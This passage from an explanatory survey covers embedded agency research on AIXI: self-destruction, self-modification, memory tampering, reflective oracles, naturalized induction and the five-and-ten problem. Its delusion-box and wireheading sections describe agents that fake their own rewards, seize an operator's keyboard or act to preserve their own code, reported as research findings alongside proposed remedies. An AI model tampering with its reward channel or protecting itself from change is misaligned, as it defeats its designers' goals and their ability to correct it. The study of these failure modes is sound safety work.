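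Small punishments are also a poor model of permanent loss, so AIXI might still jump to find out whether there was a large reward at the bottom. The defender proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell so that it would expect to return there if its body were destroyed. Bensinger's character objects that this false belief would either make AIXI avoid harmless things or disappear as AIXI gathered evidence.

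Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. He argues that people believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine. But people also had pain to protect them, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves seriously. Designers could give a robot something similar by fitting sensors that lower its reward when its body is under strain. AIXI could then learn to avoid these drops in reward before learning that they indicate strain on its body.

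Cole Wyeth asked whether AIXI could learn that its own thinking was physical if engineers interfered with its hardware. He and Hutter disagreed until they realised they were using different definitions of AIXI. The standard definition covers only histories in which AIXI chose every action, so it does not specify what AIXI should do after an electrode has forced an action it would not have chosen.

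The simplest extension keeps the forced action in the history and continues from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a game controller from a friend who has been playing badly. The new player learns nothing about how the game works from the friend's mistakes, just as AIXI would learn nothing about its own vulnerability from the electrode.

Wyeth proposed that AIXI should instead use its percepts to recalculate what it would have done in every earlier cycle, and treat those choices as its real actions. Suppose AIXI would have raised its left arm, but the electrode made it raise the right one. In the recalculated history, AIXI chose "left" and saw the right arm go up, so it has evidence that something interfered. The specialist's example of the swapped commands implicitly relies on this second definition.

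Wyeth proved that the recalculating agent copes with interference as well as the specialist had claimed. Let $\mu$ be the environment and $f$ a rule that changes the agent's actions before they take effect. The agent sees each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI would in an environment that combines $\mu$ and $f$, so its expected reward is the same.

His argument about the anvil is less formal. Before engineers gave AIXI powerful arms, they would reversibly interfere with its hardware. It would learn that magnets and electrodes disrupt its actions according to the laws of physics, and infer that an anvil would disrupt them permanently. It could never believe that its choices depended on its chip, but it would protect the chip anyway. Fox's *Anvil Problem* mentions a redefinition of this sort as a possible practical fix.

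This makes near misses useful if someone arranges them. Wyeth accepts that AIXI might never infer that it is part of the universe just from noticing that computers exist. AIXI could still be surprised by a danger unlike any that engineers had shown it, though such dangers surprise people too.

Upgrades are harder to handle than damage. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and more computing power would improve the approximation. When the upgraded machine recalculated its earlier choices, it might get different answers and mistake its old limitations for outside interference. Wyeth could not prove how such a machine would behave.

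The original objection, that AIXI cannot take account of its own destruction at all, is therefore too strong. The objection about changes to the decision process still stands, although nobody has turned it into a general proof that AIXI must fail. Wyeth looked for such a proof before writing his 2025 paper with Hutter, but neither of them could find a solid version.

### Code that the agent can rewrite

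In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring studied an agent that can change its own program. The program is stored in the environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Each action includes the text of the program that the agent will use in the next cycle. The environment can read this text but cannot alter it.

An environment can put pressure on an agent just by reading its program, because it can make rewards depend on the program's code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a test case that Orseau and Ring devised, in which the agent can get the most reward only by turning itself into a program that repeats one default action forever. An agent that maximises reward makes this change, because it values intelligence only as a way of getting reward.

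Suppose the agent now earns 0.7 per cycle and is 80% sure that it would earn 1 per cycle as a simpleton. If it is wrong, it would earn nothing as a simpleton. The change has an expected reward of 0.8 per cycle, so the agent makes it. In the other 20% of cases, it earns nothing from then on and can no longer change its mind. Orseau and Ring call such agents mortal, because they can make themselves unable to pursue their goals.

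*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and evaluates them by its current goals. Suppose a chess program could change its goal from winning to doing nothing. It would reject the change if it used its current goal to evaluate it, because its successor would lose every game, whereas it would rate the change highly if it used the new goal, because doing nothing would satisfy that goal completely.

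This safeguard would not stop an agent from accepting a genuine Simpleton Gambit, because the offer is good by the agent's current standard. It also applies only to perfectly rational agents. If an agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, the ability to change itself can make its performance deteriorate exponentially.

*Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers connecting the output of AIXI*tl*, the bounded version of AIXI, to its own source code, and points out that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. One reader replied that it would still be AIXI*tl* in the first cycle. But it would start without a good model of what its changes did, so it would very probably replace itself with something useless.

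### Memory that the world can rewrite

AIXI chooses each action based on a complete and accurate record of its past. A physical machine would store that record in the world, where an accident or an enemy could change it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment edit the agent's memory but not its code, and asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect the edits.

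An agent can sometimes detect that its memory has been altered. If it is deterministic, it can work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded past, and a different action in the record means that the record has been changed. But the environment can alter the record without being detected. For example, it might let the record grow by ten entries, delete the last five, and alter the final observation that remains. No recorded action comes after that observation, so nothing in the record conflicts with it. The environment can repeat this for as long as the agent runs.

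A reliable clock would reveal the missing entries, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue that a reward-seeking agent can still be fooled without limit, because in some environments it stops exploring and becomes predictable. Once the environment can predict the agent's actions, it can write a false history that has the right length and includes those actions. The same is true of an agent that seeks only correct predictions. A knowledge-seeking agent is much harder to predict, and they argue that an environment could deceive an agent of this kind only a limited number of times if the agent had such a clock.

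They also prove that choosing at random can be better than any deterministic policy. Suppose there are two actions, L and R. After the first cycle, the environment gives the agent a particular memory, M, and a reward of 0. The environment records the agent's next action and gives it memory M again. From the third cycle on, it compares each action with the recorded one. The agent gets a reward of 0 and memory M if they match, or a reward of 1 and a different memory if they differ.

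A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory. If it chose L the first time it had memory M, it will choose L every time and earn nothing. An agent that tosses a coin will differ from its noted action about half the time, so it earns an average of 1/2. AIXI is deterministic, but this doesn't reduce its reward in the usual setting, where its memory is intact.

The theorem depends on the agent having no information except its memory. With a reliable clock, a deterministic agent could choose L in the second cycle and R in every later one, and so earn 1 each time. Random choice helps because nothing else in this environment can make the agent vary its behaviour.

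Designing an agent that takes account of such editing is also hard. The agent does not know what it did before, or even how many cycles have passed. To work out how it reached its present memory, it has to work out what it would have done with each memory it might have had earlier, which in turn depends on how it would have reached that earlier memory. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by giving equal probability to all possible past action sequences of the same length, but they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

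### The delusion box

An agent's sensors are also part of the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. The box can replace any observation or reward before the agent receives it, and the agent can program the box as part of each action. The paper compares four agents that differ only in what they try to maximise.

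| Agent | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes | It can set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Yes | It can fake the observations that count as success sooner than it can achieve the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Not consistently | It learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself |

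Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the reward-seeking agent must be that the box exists before it is certain to use it. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn without using the box if there were one. Using the box is worth at least $p$, since it gives a reward of 1 if it works. Ignoring the box is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will use the box if $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

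Orseau told Muehlhauser that the knowledge-seeking agent is different because it cannot fake knowledge, since anything it put into its own observations would be something it already knew. But he admitted that the original version could mistake noise for information and stare forever at an untuned television. He was then working on a version without this defect.

Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that controls the box can get a reward of 1 in every cycle unless something changes its code. They argue that in a simple case, where the only alternative program is a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The reward-seeking agent can fake its rewards and still receive accurate information about threats. The prediction-seeking agent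 faces a worse choice, because the box hides the real world from it, including anything that might be about to alter its code.

According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed levers to stimulate their own brains through electrodes.

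*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small grid world where an agent that steps on a particular tile can alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about $10^{16}$. It cannot get close to that reward without altering its sensors, so wireheading is the rational choice for an agent that maximises the reward it receives. Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami (2019) used the same software for *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, in which agents can reach some of their own internal parts. They define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if it behaves differently from a fully dualist agent that cannot reach those parts.

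The dualist model does not by itself prevent wireheading. AIXI's sensors can be part of its environment even when its computation is not, and its hypotheses include programs in which stepping on a tile produces enormous rewards. AIXI can model this situation correctly, but it maximizes the number on its reward channel, and its designers wanted something else.

One response to wireheading is to give the agent goals about the state of the world in its model rather than about its percepts. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in 2012 that wireheading is not a problem for such an agent. For example, a robot whose goal is clean dishes gains nothing by covering its camera with a picture of clean dishes. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts the argument for some goals but gives a counterexample for others. The world in the agent's model includes its own sensors,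 so the agent can satisfy some goals by tampering with those sensors.

Another response is to make the agent more cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent whose reward is a number that a human operator types on a keyboard. The agent cannot tell whether it earns reward by satisfying the operator or by getting the number typed, because the two have always gone together so far. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst hypothesis it takes seriously. Seizing the keyboard would earn very little under the hypothesis that reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, so the pessimistic agent leaves the keyboard alone.

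The anonymous specialist who replied to Bensinger also suggested that a pessimistic AIXI might be easy to control and still very capable, though somebody would have to push it to do anything. Such an agent would be less likely to drop an anvil on itself to see what happens.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other ways of cheating on a reward. A program that wins a game through a bug is exploiting a badly chosen measure of success, which its designers can improve. A better measure does not help if the agent can alter the measurement itself. The paper concludes that designers must prevent agents from controlling their reward signals at all. For that one channel, they would have to build a protected boundary like the one AIXI's model assumes around its computation.

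## World models that must fit inside the world

A complete model of the world that contains an agent would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's model of itself would need to be as big as the whole agent, which would leave no room for modelling everything else. Protecting the agent's reward channel would not help with this problem.

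Even if an agent can store a full description of its world, using it to predict events means working out what will happen before it happens. The description may be small enough to store, since a program can contain its own source code and the laws of physics may be short enough to write down. But the agent's own calculations are among the events it has to predict, so an exact simulation of the world would have to simulate itself and could never run ahead of the world.

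### What an agent loses without realizability

Bayesian learning starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. Proofs that it reaches the truth usually assume realizability, meaning the true environment is among the hypotheses. An agent too small to hold an accurate hypothesis about its world cannot meet that condition.

The agent still keeps one guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant compare hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. Let $\pi(h)$ be its initial trust in expert $h$, and let $h(e)$ be the probability that this expert gives to the percepts $e$ that actually occur. The agent's own probability for them, $M(e)$, is a weighted average over all the experts, so it is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. Taking logarithms gives

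$$-\log_2 M(e) \le -\log_2 h(e) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The terms $-\log_2 M(e)$ and $-\log_2 h(e)$ are losses in bits. The less probability a predictor gave to what happened, the larger its loss. If the agent starts with a trust of 1/8 in some expert, its loss will exceed that expert's by at most 3 bits, however long it runs and even if every expert is wrong.

But an agent can do nearly as well as its best expert without ever approaching the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 3/4 or that it is 1/4, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After four more heads than tails, the odds are 81 to 1, and the agent gives the next head a probability of about 74%. With enough further tosses, it will become just as confident of the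 opposite bias, and it will swing between the two forever. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability an agent may also be wrong about averages, hidden variables and what causes what.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates of each probability that never fall and that approach the true value, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. AIXI's choices are harder to compute, because it has to identify the action with the highest expected reward, and estimates that may still change do not settle which action that is. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI's own actions also come from a process outside its hypothesis class, so learning to predict them is an unrealizable problem.

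Demski and Garrabrant warn against concluding that AIXI must believe its world is computable. AIXI will predict almost as well as any computable predictor, whatever the world is like, by the argument about experts. But the known proofs that AIXI or its variants act well all assume realizability. Their deeper complaint is that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than its environment.

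Limiting AIXI's computation does not let it model a world that contains it. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a predictor that runs only programs up to a certain length, each for at most $t$ steps per turn. If it runs 1,000 programs for 1,000 steps each, it needs a million steps per turn. Any world that computes this predictor must take at least that many steps, but the predictor's hypotheses include only worlds that take 1,000 or fewer, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

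### How reflective oracles avoid the liar paradox

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can run into paradoxes of self-reference. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road under construction while the builders look at each map and then build a different route, so no map can be correct. Rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other face a similar problem. If each player's program runs the other's, neither finishes.

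In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no Turing machine can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Ordinary oracles would not let AIXI predict itself, because a halting oracle answers questions about ordinary machines but not about machines that use the oracle. A stronger oracle could answer questions about those machines, but not about machines that use it, and so on without end.

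In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an oracle that can answer questions about its own users. Each question is whether a machine $T$, given an input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given value $p$. The machine may toss coins and consult the same oracle. If $T$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$, the oracle must answer 1, for yes. If $T$ outputs 0 with a probability greater than $1-p$, the oracle must answer 0, for no. Otherwise, it may answer at random.

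Now take a machine that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, the machine would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and at that threshold the rules allow a random answer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that every reflective oracle has to answer this query with a fair coin flip.

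An agent with a reflective oracle can predict a machine's output without running it. It first asks the oracle whether the probability of a 1 is above 1/2. If the answer is yes, it asks about 3/4, and if not, about 1/4. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to less than a thousandth. This works even for a machine that might run forever, because the oracle treats the missing probability as if it belonged to one of the outputs. A reflective agent therefore cannot represent its death as missing probability the way Martin and colleagues proposed for AIXI.

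Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, used such an oracle to build a predictor whose hypotheses include worlds that contain the predictor. They tested it on an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor's probability for each bit converges to 1/2, the correct answer. They also defined a reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds containing other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in one of these worlds, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

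### The grain of truth problem

In game theory, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each assigns some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing their best responses, and the set of strategies a player considers possible may not include the best responses to its own members.

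Leike and colleagues give an example from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players consider only strategies that cooperate until some round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects the opponent to defect in round 10 may do best by defecting in round 9, which is one of these strategies. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

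Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a much larger set of policies. It contains every computable policy, as well as the Bayes-optimal policies for players who are uncertain which policies in the set the others follow. They also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers.

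The program works through a numbered list of all possible questions. At stage $k$, it guesses how often the oracle answers 1 to each of the first $k$ questions, in multiples of $2^{-k}$. At stage 3, for example, the guesses can be 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. It then runs the machines in those questions for $k$ steps to check whether any guess breaks the oracle's rules. The guesses that pass form a tree, which the program searches for a branch it can extend forever. Anyone can stop the program and use its current guesses, but nobody can tell how good they are. Leike and colleagues also show that no machine can use reflective oracles to decide which programs halt, because the random answers provide too little information.

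Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian players who do not know the rules of the game may fail to approach a Nash equilibrium because they explore too little, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior. Leike and colleagues proved that players who use Thompson sampling explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

Leike and Taylor later corrected this work with Wyeth and Hutter. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned Bayesian players in a known game. The new paper supplies that proof. It also extends limit-computable oracles from machines that output 0 or 1 to machines with any finite set of outputs, and applies them to an agent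 that predicts its own policy.

### What reflective agents still assume

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. It can learn about worlds that contain it, and it may be easier to approximate than the original AIXI. One serious limitation they name is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. A faster processor is useless to an agent that already calculates everything instantly, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

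The agents also have to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers each ask the oracle which side of the road the other will choose, then choose the same side. "Both left" and "both right" are equally consistent, and the oracle's answers determine which one happens. If the drivers used different oracles, they could collide even though each was certain of the other's choice.

As Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge, the real world does not contain reflective oracles. A physical agent may have what researchers call logical uncertainty, which means that it knows a rule without knowing what follows from it, just as a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Demski and Garrabrant explain that starting with a prior over mathematical statements and updating it after each proof fails for a reason similar to the coin example. No computable prior contains a fully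 correct hypothesis about mathematics, so the agent's beliefs can swing wildly as it proves more theorems. They mention "logical induction", which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, as an early attempt at a better method. It requires only that nobody can exploit the agent's beliefs with bets based on quickly computable facts.

### Naturalized induction

Reflective oracles let an agent reason about computations like its own, but a physical agent must also work out which part of the universe it is. Soares calls the task of learning about a universe that computes the learner "naturalized induction". He argues that nobody has stated the problem properly, because three choices that were easy for Solomonoff are difficult here.

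The first choice is which environments to consider. Most programs do not contain the agent, so it would be strange to judge the agent by how well it predicts them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a universe to contain an algorithm, a problem similar to the one raised by Putnam's rock. The set of environments must also include the real universe, and Soares warns against assuming today's physics, since physicists once thought the world was Newtonian.

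Theorists must also decide how to score the agent. Solomonoff's predictor receives one bit per turn and can only predict the next one. A physical agent can build new sensors, or make its surroundings easier to predict by destroying everything complicated. Finally, theorists must specify which possible universes are simple, and therefore more probable.

Soares illustrates the difference with a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or it can try to get all ten by solving a very hard mathematical problem. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent's reward therefore depends on how much heat its own thinking produces. Hutter's model leaves this out because thinking has no physical effects in it.

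Bensinger, who wrote the posts about AIXI and the anvil, suggested dividing a naturalized agent's beliefs into three parts. Demski and Garrabrant summarise these as the agent's knowledge of itself from introspection, its hypotheses about the physical universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the first two.

For example, suppose a robot's camera has a single pixel, so each percept is 1 or 0. One physical hypothesis describes a lamp, the light reaching the camera and a memory cell that holds 3 volts when the lamp is on and 0.2 volts when it is off. This description contains voltages but no percepts, so by itself it doesn't predict what the robot will experience. The robot also needs a bridge hypothesis, such as "I receive a 1 when that cell holds more than 2 volts, and otherwise a 0".

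Suppose the robot thinks the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. It assigns a probability of 90% to this bridge and 10% to a reversed bridge, in which a high voltage produces a 0. If it receives a 1, then either the lamp is on and the first bridge is right, or the lamp is off and the bridge is reversed. These combinations had probabilities of 45% and 5%, so the robot should now be 90% sure the lamp is on. If it then shines a torch into its camera and receives a 0, it should conclude that the bridge is reversed rather than that torches make things dark. It could also predict that its percepts will end if an anvil crushes the cell.

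An AIXI hypothesis that simulates the robot's surroundings already contains part of such a bridge, but that part covers only the agent's percepts. A naturalized agent would also have to identify the physical events that make up its memories, calculations and choices.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is the right structure, and say it is certainly not how we imagine babies learning. Each physical hypothesis describes the universe as if from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a "view from nowhere". The proposal is also still dualist in its descriptions, because the agent represents its experience and its circuits separately and then has to connect them.

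An agent may not need to begin with the correct bridge. A defender of ordinary learning might argue that people start out as intuitive dualists and change their minds when they learn what drugs and injuries do to thought, and that an AI system could perhaps do the same without any special design. But evidence can only lead a learner to a hypothesis it can consider, and none of AIXI's hypotheses includes the process that chooses its actions.

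### A finite agent in an infinite world

In 2024, the reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. An agent that cannot store the best solution to every situation may do better to keep adjusting to its current situation than to follow a fixed policy. Experimenters usually imitate a big world by limiting the agent's memory or the size of its neural network, but these limits are arbitrary and a designer can always remove them.

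In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent's position inside its environment. They define a "universal-local environment" as one that can carry out any computation and in which every part follows the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on the current colours of the cell and its eight neighbours. Predicting its colour two steps ahead requires knowing the 5 by 5 block of cells centred on it.

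The agent is an automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of internal states, and it occupies some of these cells. Some of them hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state. The environment's own rule updates all of them, so nothing outside the environment computes the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if only the input cells can influence the internal state over a given number of steps, the automaton behaves exactly like an ordinary policy that observes part of its environment. The standard model of agent and environment then correctly describes one region of a single physical process. But the input has to include everything that crosses the boundary, even something that wrecks the agent's internal state.

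Because the automaton is finite, it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. With ten internal cells, each black or white, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 updates and repeat itself from then on, so it could not signal once every 2,000 updates. A larger automaton has a higher limit, but the environment is infinite and always exceeds it. The environment may also need several steps to carry out one step of the automaton, in which case the automaton would miss the fastest events around it.

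To measure how well an agent keeps adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues propose "interactivity":

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour given the past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from past behaviour. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent trying to maximise a computable version of the measure does worse if it stops learning.

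The second result depends heavily on the choice of goal. The computable version compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If learning stops, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero by definition. The theorem does not show that an agent with some other goal, such as collecting rewards, must keep learning in a big world. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

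In their experiments, the agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and planned 10 steps ahead. They compared two kinds of neural network with up to four layers. Networks with only linear operations kept their interactivity high, and adding layers increased it much more than widening each layer did. In networks with the nonlinear operations common in deep learning, interactivity soon fell to a low level and the actions had no predictable pattern. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that training through 10 steps of a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer network, and the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The experiments had no external environment, so they tested how well each network could keep learning from its own behaviour rather than how an agent copes with a world larger than itself.

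## Choosing when the choice is itself an event in the world

To choose between two actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. This is straightforward in the dualist model because the environment is a function that takes actions as input. To work out what would happen if it pressed R instead of L, the agent feeds R into the function and leaves everything else unchanged. AIXI can do this for every action because nothing in its hypotheses determines which action it will take.

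An embedded agent has no such function. A full description of its world already settles what it will do, so asking what would happen if it acted differently means asking about an event that the description rules out. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes the smaller of two sums of money without making a logical error.

### The five-and-ten problem

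Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and can work out that it will take the 10. To evaluate taking the 5 with ordinary conditional probability, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the 5. That probability is zero, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that relies on logical proof can fail in a more surprising way. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, an agent and a universe, that can refer to each other's source code. The universe pays 10 dollars if the agent outputs 10, and 5 dollars if it outputs 5. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets $x$, and if the agent takes 10, it gets $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5.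 Otherwise it takes the 10.

Taking the 5 gives 5 and taking the 10 gives 10, so one would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the 10. But let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. An agent that searches long enough finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the universe pays 5.
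3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the 10.
4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this much from the source code of the two programs.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.

$P$ therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5 dollars. It leaves the 10 because it has proved that if it takes the 10, it gets nothing, and this conditional is true only because the agent leaves the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Extra thinking time does not help, because the agent makes the mistake only if it has enough time to find the proof. AIXI would avoid this problem if it knew the universe program, since it would feed in 10 and see what came out.

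Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the agent take the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 only by default. A fairer agent would search for proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and then take the better action. In this universe it takes the 10, because the correct sentence has a very short proof. But someone could replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to predict. The correct sentence would then need a longer proof, while the spurious proof would stay about as short, so the agent would find the spurious proof first.

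### Doubt and experiment as remedies

A little doubt about what it will do spares the agent the division by zero, but does not make its expectations sensible. People often point out that every real agent has such doubt, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects terrible results from going right, because an agent with damaged circuits would do many other harmful things. If that is why it always goes left, its choice has nothing to do with the right-hand path itself. Doubt does not necessarily prevent the spurious proof either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

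Designers could instead force the agent to try every action from time to time, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. An agent that sometimes takes the 10 dollars learns that doing so gets it 10 dollars. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Designers can ensure this with a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

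Even then, an experiment shows only the results of an unpredictable action, which may differ from those of a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that happens only as a random experiment, or may see no point in punishing it. The agent could therefore learn from experiments that stealing benefits it, although an agent that stole on purpose would not get the job.

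People take the 10 dollars without this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the 10 may think she would "have to be blind" to take the 5. That is an odd prediction, but she still expects the 5 to be worse. A defender of the dualist model could say that people manage this by ignoring themselves and considering only what each bill is worth. Demski and Garrabrant partly agree. They note that anyone who describes a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent fits, "which is most of the work". But an agent inside the world has to make that division itself, and nobody has explained how.

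### A game against an exact copy

The division is harder to make when the world contains a second copy of the agent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, consider an agent that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and knows it. The agent's rewards are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
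| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects, assuming that a choice changes only what it causes. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward given that the agent takes it, whether or not the action causes the reward.

The agent's choice has no causal influence on the copy's. Whatever the copy does, defecting earns the agent 1 more than cooperating, so the causal theory recommends defecting. But the two programs are identical and have the same information, so they make the same choice. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the evidential theory recommends cooperating.

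The causal theorist objects that an agent should choose an action for what it brings about, not for what it reveals. The evidential theorist replies that the two copies could get rewards of 3 and 0 only by acting differently, which they cannot do. The two theorists agree about how the programs work but disagree about which world the agent should imagine when it considers doing otherwise, as in the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has less control over agents that merely resemble it, but they do not know how to make this precise.

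The same difficulty arises with anyone who can predict the agent well. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so if she would show a low card, he can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never showed her card, Bob would always say 1/2 and she would lose 25 cents.

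Before the draw, Alice would like to commit to hiding the card, but once she sees a low card, she should show it under both causal and evidential decision theory. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she should do whatever would have seemed best beforehand, so she hides the card. Demski and Garrabrant find this elegant but point out that it works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

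### One distribution for actions and percepts

An evidential agent needs to know how likely its own actions are in each possible world, and AIXI's hypotheses don't contain this information. Hutter had already suggested fixing this by treating the agent's actions, like its percepts, as random variables drawn from the universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the resulting agent in 2025 and called it joint AIXI. Other researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved that it would.

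Each of joint AIXI's hypotheses predicts the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the action under consideration, and $\nu_i(h,a)$ the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to all of it, including the actions. If $w_i$ is the hypothesis's initial weight and $\xi_U$ is the weighted sum over all hypotheses, its weight becomes

$$w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi_U(h,a)}.$$

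A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's action and loses weight if it did not. In AIXI, only percepts change the weights.

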